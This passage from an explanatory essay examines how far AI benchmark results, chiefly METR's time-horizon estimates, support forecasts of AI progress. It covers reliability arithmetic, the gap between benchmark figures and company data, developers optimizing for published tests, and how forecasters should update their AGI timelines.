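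2. A model attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. The human time at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. The record had been about an hour in March 2025, which implies a doubling every 4.2 months. METR reports a slightly faster trend, with a doubling about every 3.6 months.

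People often share METR's chart as a sign that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes. But a model with a 27-hour horizon fails half of all 27-hour tasks. If it were equally likely to go wrong in every hour, its chance of completing a task of *t* hours would be 2^(−*t*/27). It would reach 80% reliability only on tasks of up to

27 × log₂(1 / 0.8) = 8.7 hours

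Some doublings of task length are also harder to achieve than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reanalyzed 26 models' results on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks taking 2 minutes. Beyond that range, difficulty rose steadily with length. A model could therefore go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

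The doubling time seems more robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take, including failed attempts, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain, and a plausible systematic error in the human times would multiply or divide them by 2.3. The doubling time could also change if METR gave the harder tasks to faster people, a possible bias that remains untested.

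Checkable tasks are also the easiest to train models on, because reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good results from bad. METR's update therefore included some tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models perform worse on hard-to-score tasks, but Kinniment and colleagues found that they are improving on those too. Exams such as MMLU and HLE contain only questions with known answers, so they test models on the kind of task that favors them most.

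The gap looks much larger in figures from the AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google had published on their internal work. At 80% reliability, the benchmark estimates for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A separate estimate for the best models on September 1 was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes.

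The 133-fold gap is probably exaggerated. Naam extrapolated the 26.7 hours from the Epoch Capabilities Index, assuming 80% reliability, but METR's own tests in November found roughly that length at only 50% reliability. Using the 8.7 hours calculated above reduces the gap to about 43-fold, close to Naam's results for matched models.

Some of what remains may come from tasks that nobody could do, an objection Naam also discusses. If 15% of the requests in a real workplace are impossible, a model must complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% of all requests. If more than a fifth are impossible, it cannot reach 80%. METR avoids most of this problem by choosing tasks that people can complete.

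A 12-minute horizon and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) can both be right, though they seem to conflict. In September the company announced that it had an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A model may finish some multi-day tasks while still failing more than a fifth of ordinary requests that take half an hour. Which figure matters more depends on whether a person has time to check the results and try again.

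### Optimizing for a published test

Once developers compete on a test, they have reason to raise their scores in ways that barely improve performance on other tasks. Suppose a month of general training raises both the test score and performance on other tasks by 4 points, while a month of practice on similar questions raises the test score by 10 points and performance on other tasks by 1. A developer that does both gains 14 points on the test and 5 on other tasks. Anyone who had seen the two rise equally in earlier models would expect a 14-point gain on other tasks, almost three times the actual gain.

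This can happen without any question leaking, so the usual checks for contamination would not detect it. Epoch AI describes SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on repairing real software, as a target of this kind. Anthropic often put it first when announcing a model, and some people's job is to raise the score. Several participants in the AI Digest survey expected rapid progress on it for this reason, but the result fell 7 points short of the median forecast.

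Sun and colleagues think the effect can be useful. In their view, progress in a field tends to speed up once it has a widely used test with checkable results, and practical use often follows. They hope developers will optimize for Agents' Last Exam, because practicing for it means practicing professional work. On this view, optimizing for a test does less harm when the test closely resembles the work people want done, and obscure questions about hummingbird bones don't resemble the work of running a business.

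Private test sets deal with part of the problem, because developers cannot train directly on questions they have never seen. Sun and colleagues published only 150 of their 1,490 tasks and plan to rotate private tasks into the public set over time. Kelly and colleagues published about 20% of their prompts. Comparing a model's scores on the public and private parts can also reveal whether it has benefited from seeing the public questions.

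Keeping the questions secret doesn't stop a developer from writing thousands of similar ones. FrontierCode 2.0's 132 tasks are private, for example, but anyone can collect other changes to open-source software and train a model on them. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes like those in FrontierMath's mostly unpublished problems.

### Whether a missed forecast should shorten timelines

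In this debate, a person's timeline is their estimate of when AI will be able to do most human work. The best argument for shortening it after exam scores exceed the person's forecast is that the forecast and the timeline often rest on the same assumptions. Someone who expected slow progress on MMLU in 2021 probably also expected modest spending on AI and few useful new methods. If the scores show that these assumptions were wrong, the timeline based on them should change too. Exam forecasts can also be checked within a year or two, whereas a timeline may take decades to test.

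How far to change it depends on how closely the exam is tied to the larger question. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance to a fast world, in which AI can do most jobs within ten years, and a 70% chance to a slow one. An exam score then comes in surprisingly high:

| View of the exam | Chance of such a score in a fast world | Chance in a slow world | New probability of a fast world |
|---|---|---|---|
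| Closely tied to ability at work | 50% | 10% | 68% |
| Loosely tied to it | 50% | 40% | 35% |

The score was equally likely in the fast world on both views, but only the first view justifies a large change in the probability. By the same reasoning, someone who takes the first view should lower the probability to 19% after a disappointing score. People who shortened their timelines because of MMLU therefore had some reason to lengthen them when HLE scores fell short of the forecasts for 2025.

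Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil disagree about how far to trust benchmarks as a proxy for progress towards AGI, which Epoch AI identifies as a crucial difference between them. Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, and at one point his median date for AGI was about 2031. Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, had publicly argued that AGI was several decades away. He can accept that scores will rise quickly without expecting AI to replace workers soon.

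Epoch AI gives RE-Bench as an example of why that position is reasonable. RE-Bench's machine learning problems are tidy, give quick feedback and rarely require doing several things at once, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code, so a good score does not imply that AI can automate the research. The AI Digest survey also fits this view, since people with short and long timelines forecast the tests about equally well. In the XPT, accuracy on short-run questions had no detectable link with beliefs about long-run risk.

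Although test scores are only weakly linked to real-world effects, those effects do not always arrive later than the scores suggest. The survey's participants forecast AI companies' revenue much less accurately than test scores. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year, and many had expected it to double or triple. Participants also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would move from "medium" to "high" in rating the risk that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and it did. But they overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when the figure was about 0.6%.

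A single surprising result can mislead even a careful forecaster. On January 14, 2026, when the record time horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best time horizon at the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours, because it had few tasks that long. By November the record was 27 hours, only slightly above Cotra's original median, although METR had since changed its tasks.

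In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all predicted that AI researchers better than any human team would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. In August, the most bullish of them had given such AI researchers only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They based the change on METR's estimates rather than exam scores: Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

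This is more direct evidence about the pace of AI research than any exam can give, but outsiders can hardly check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.
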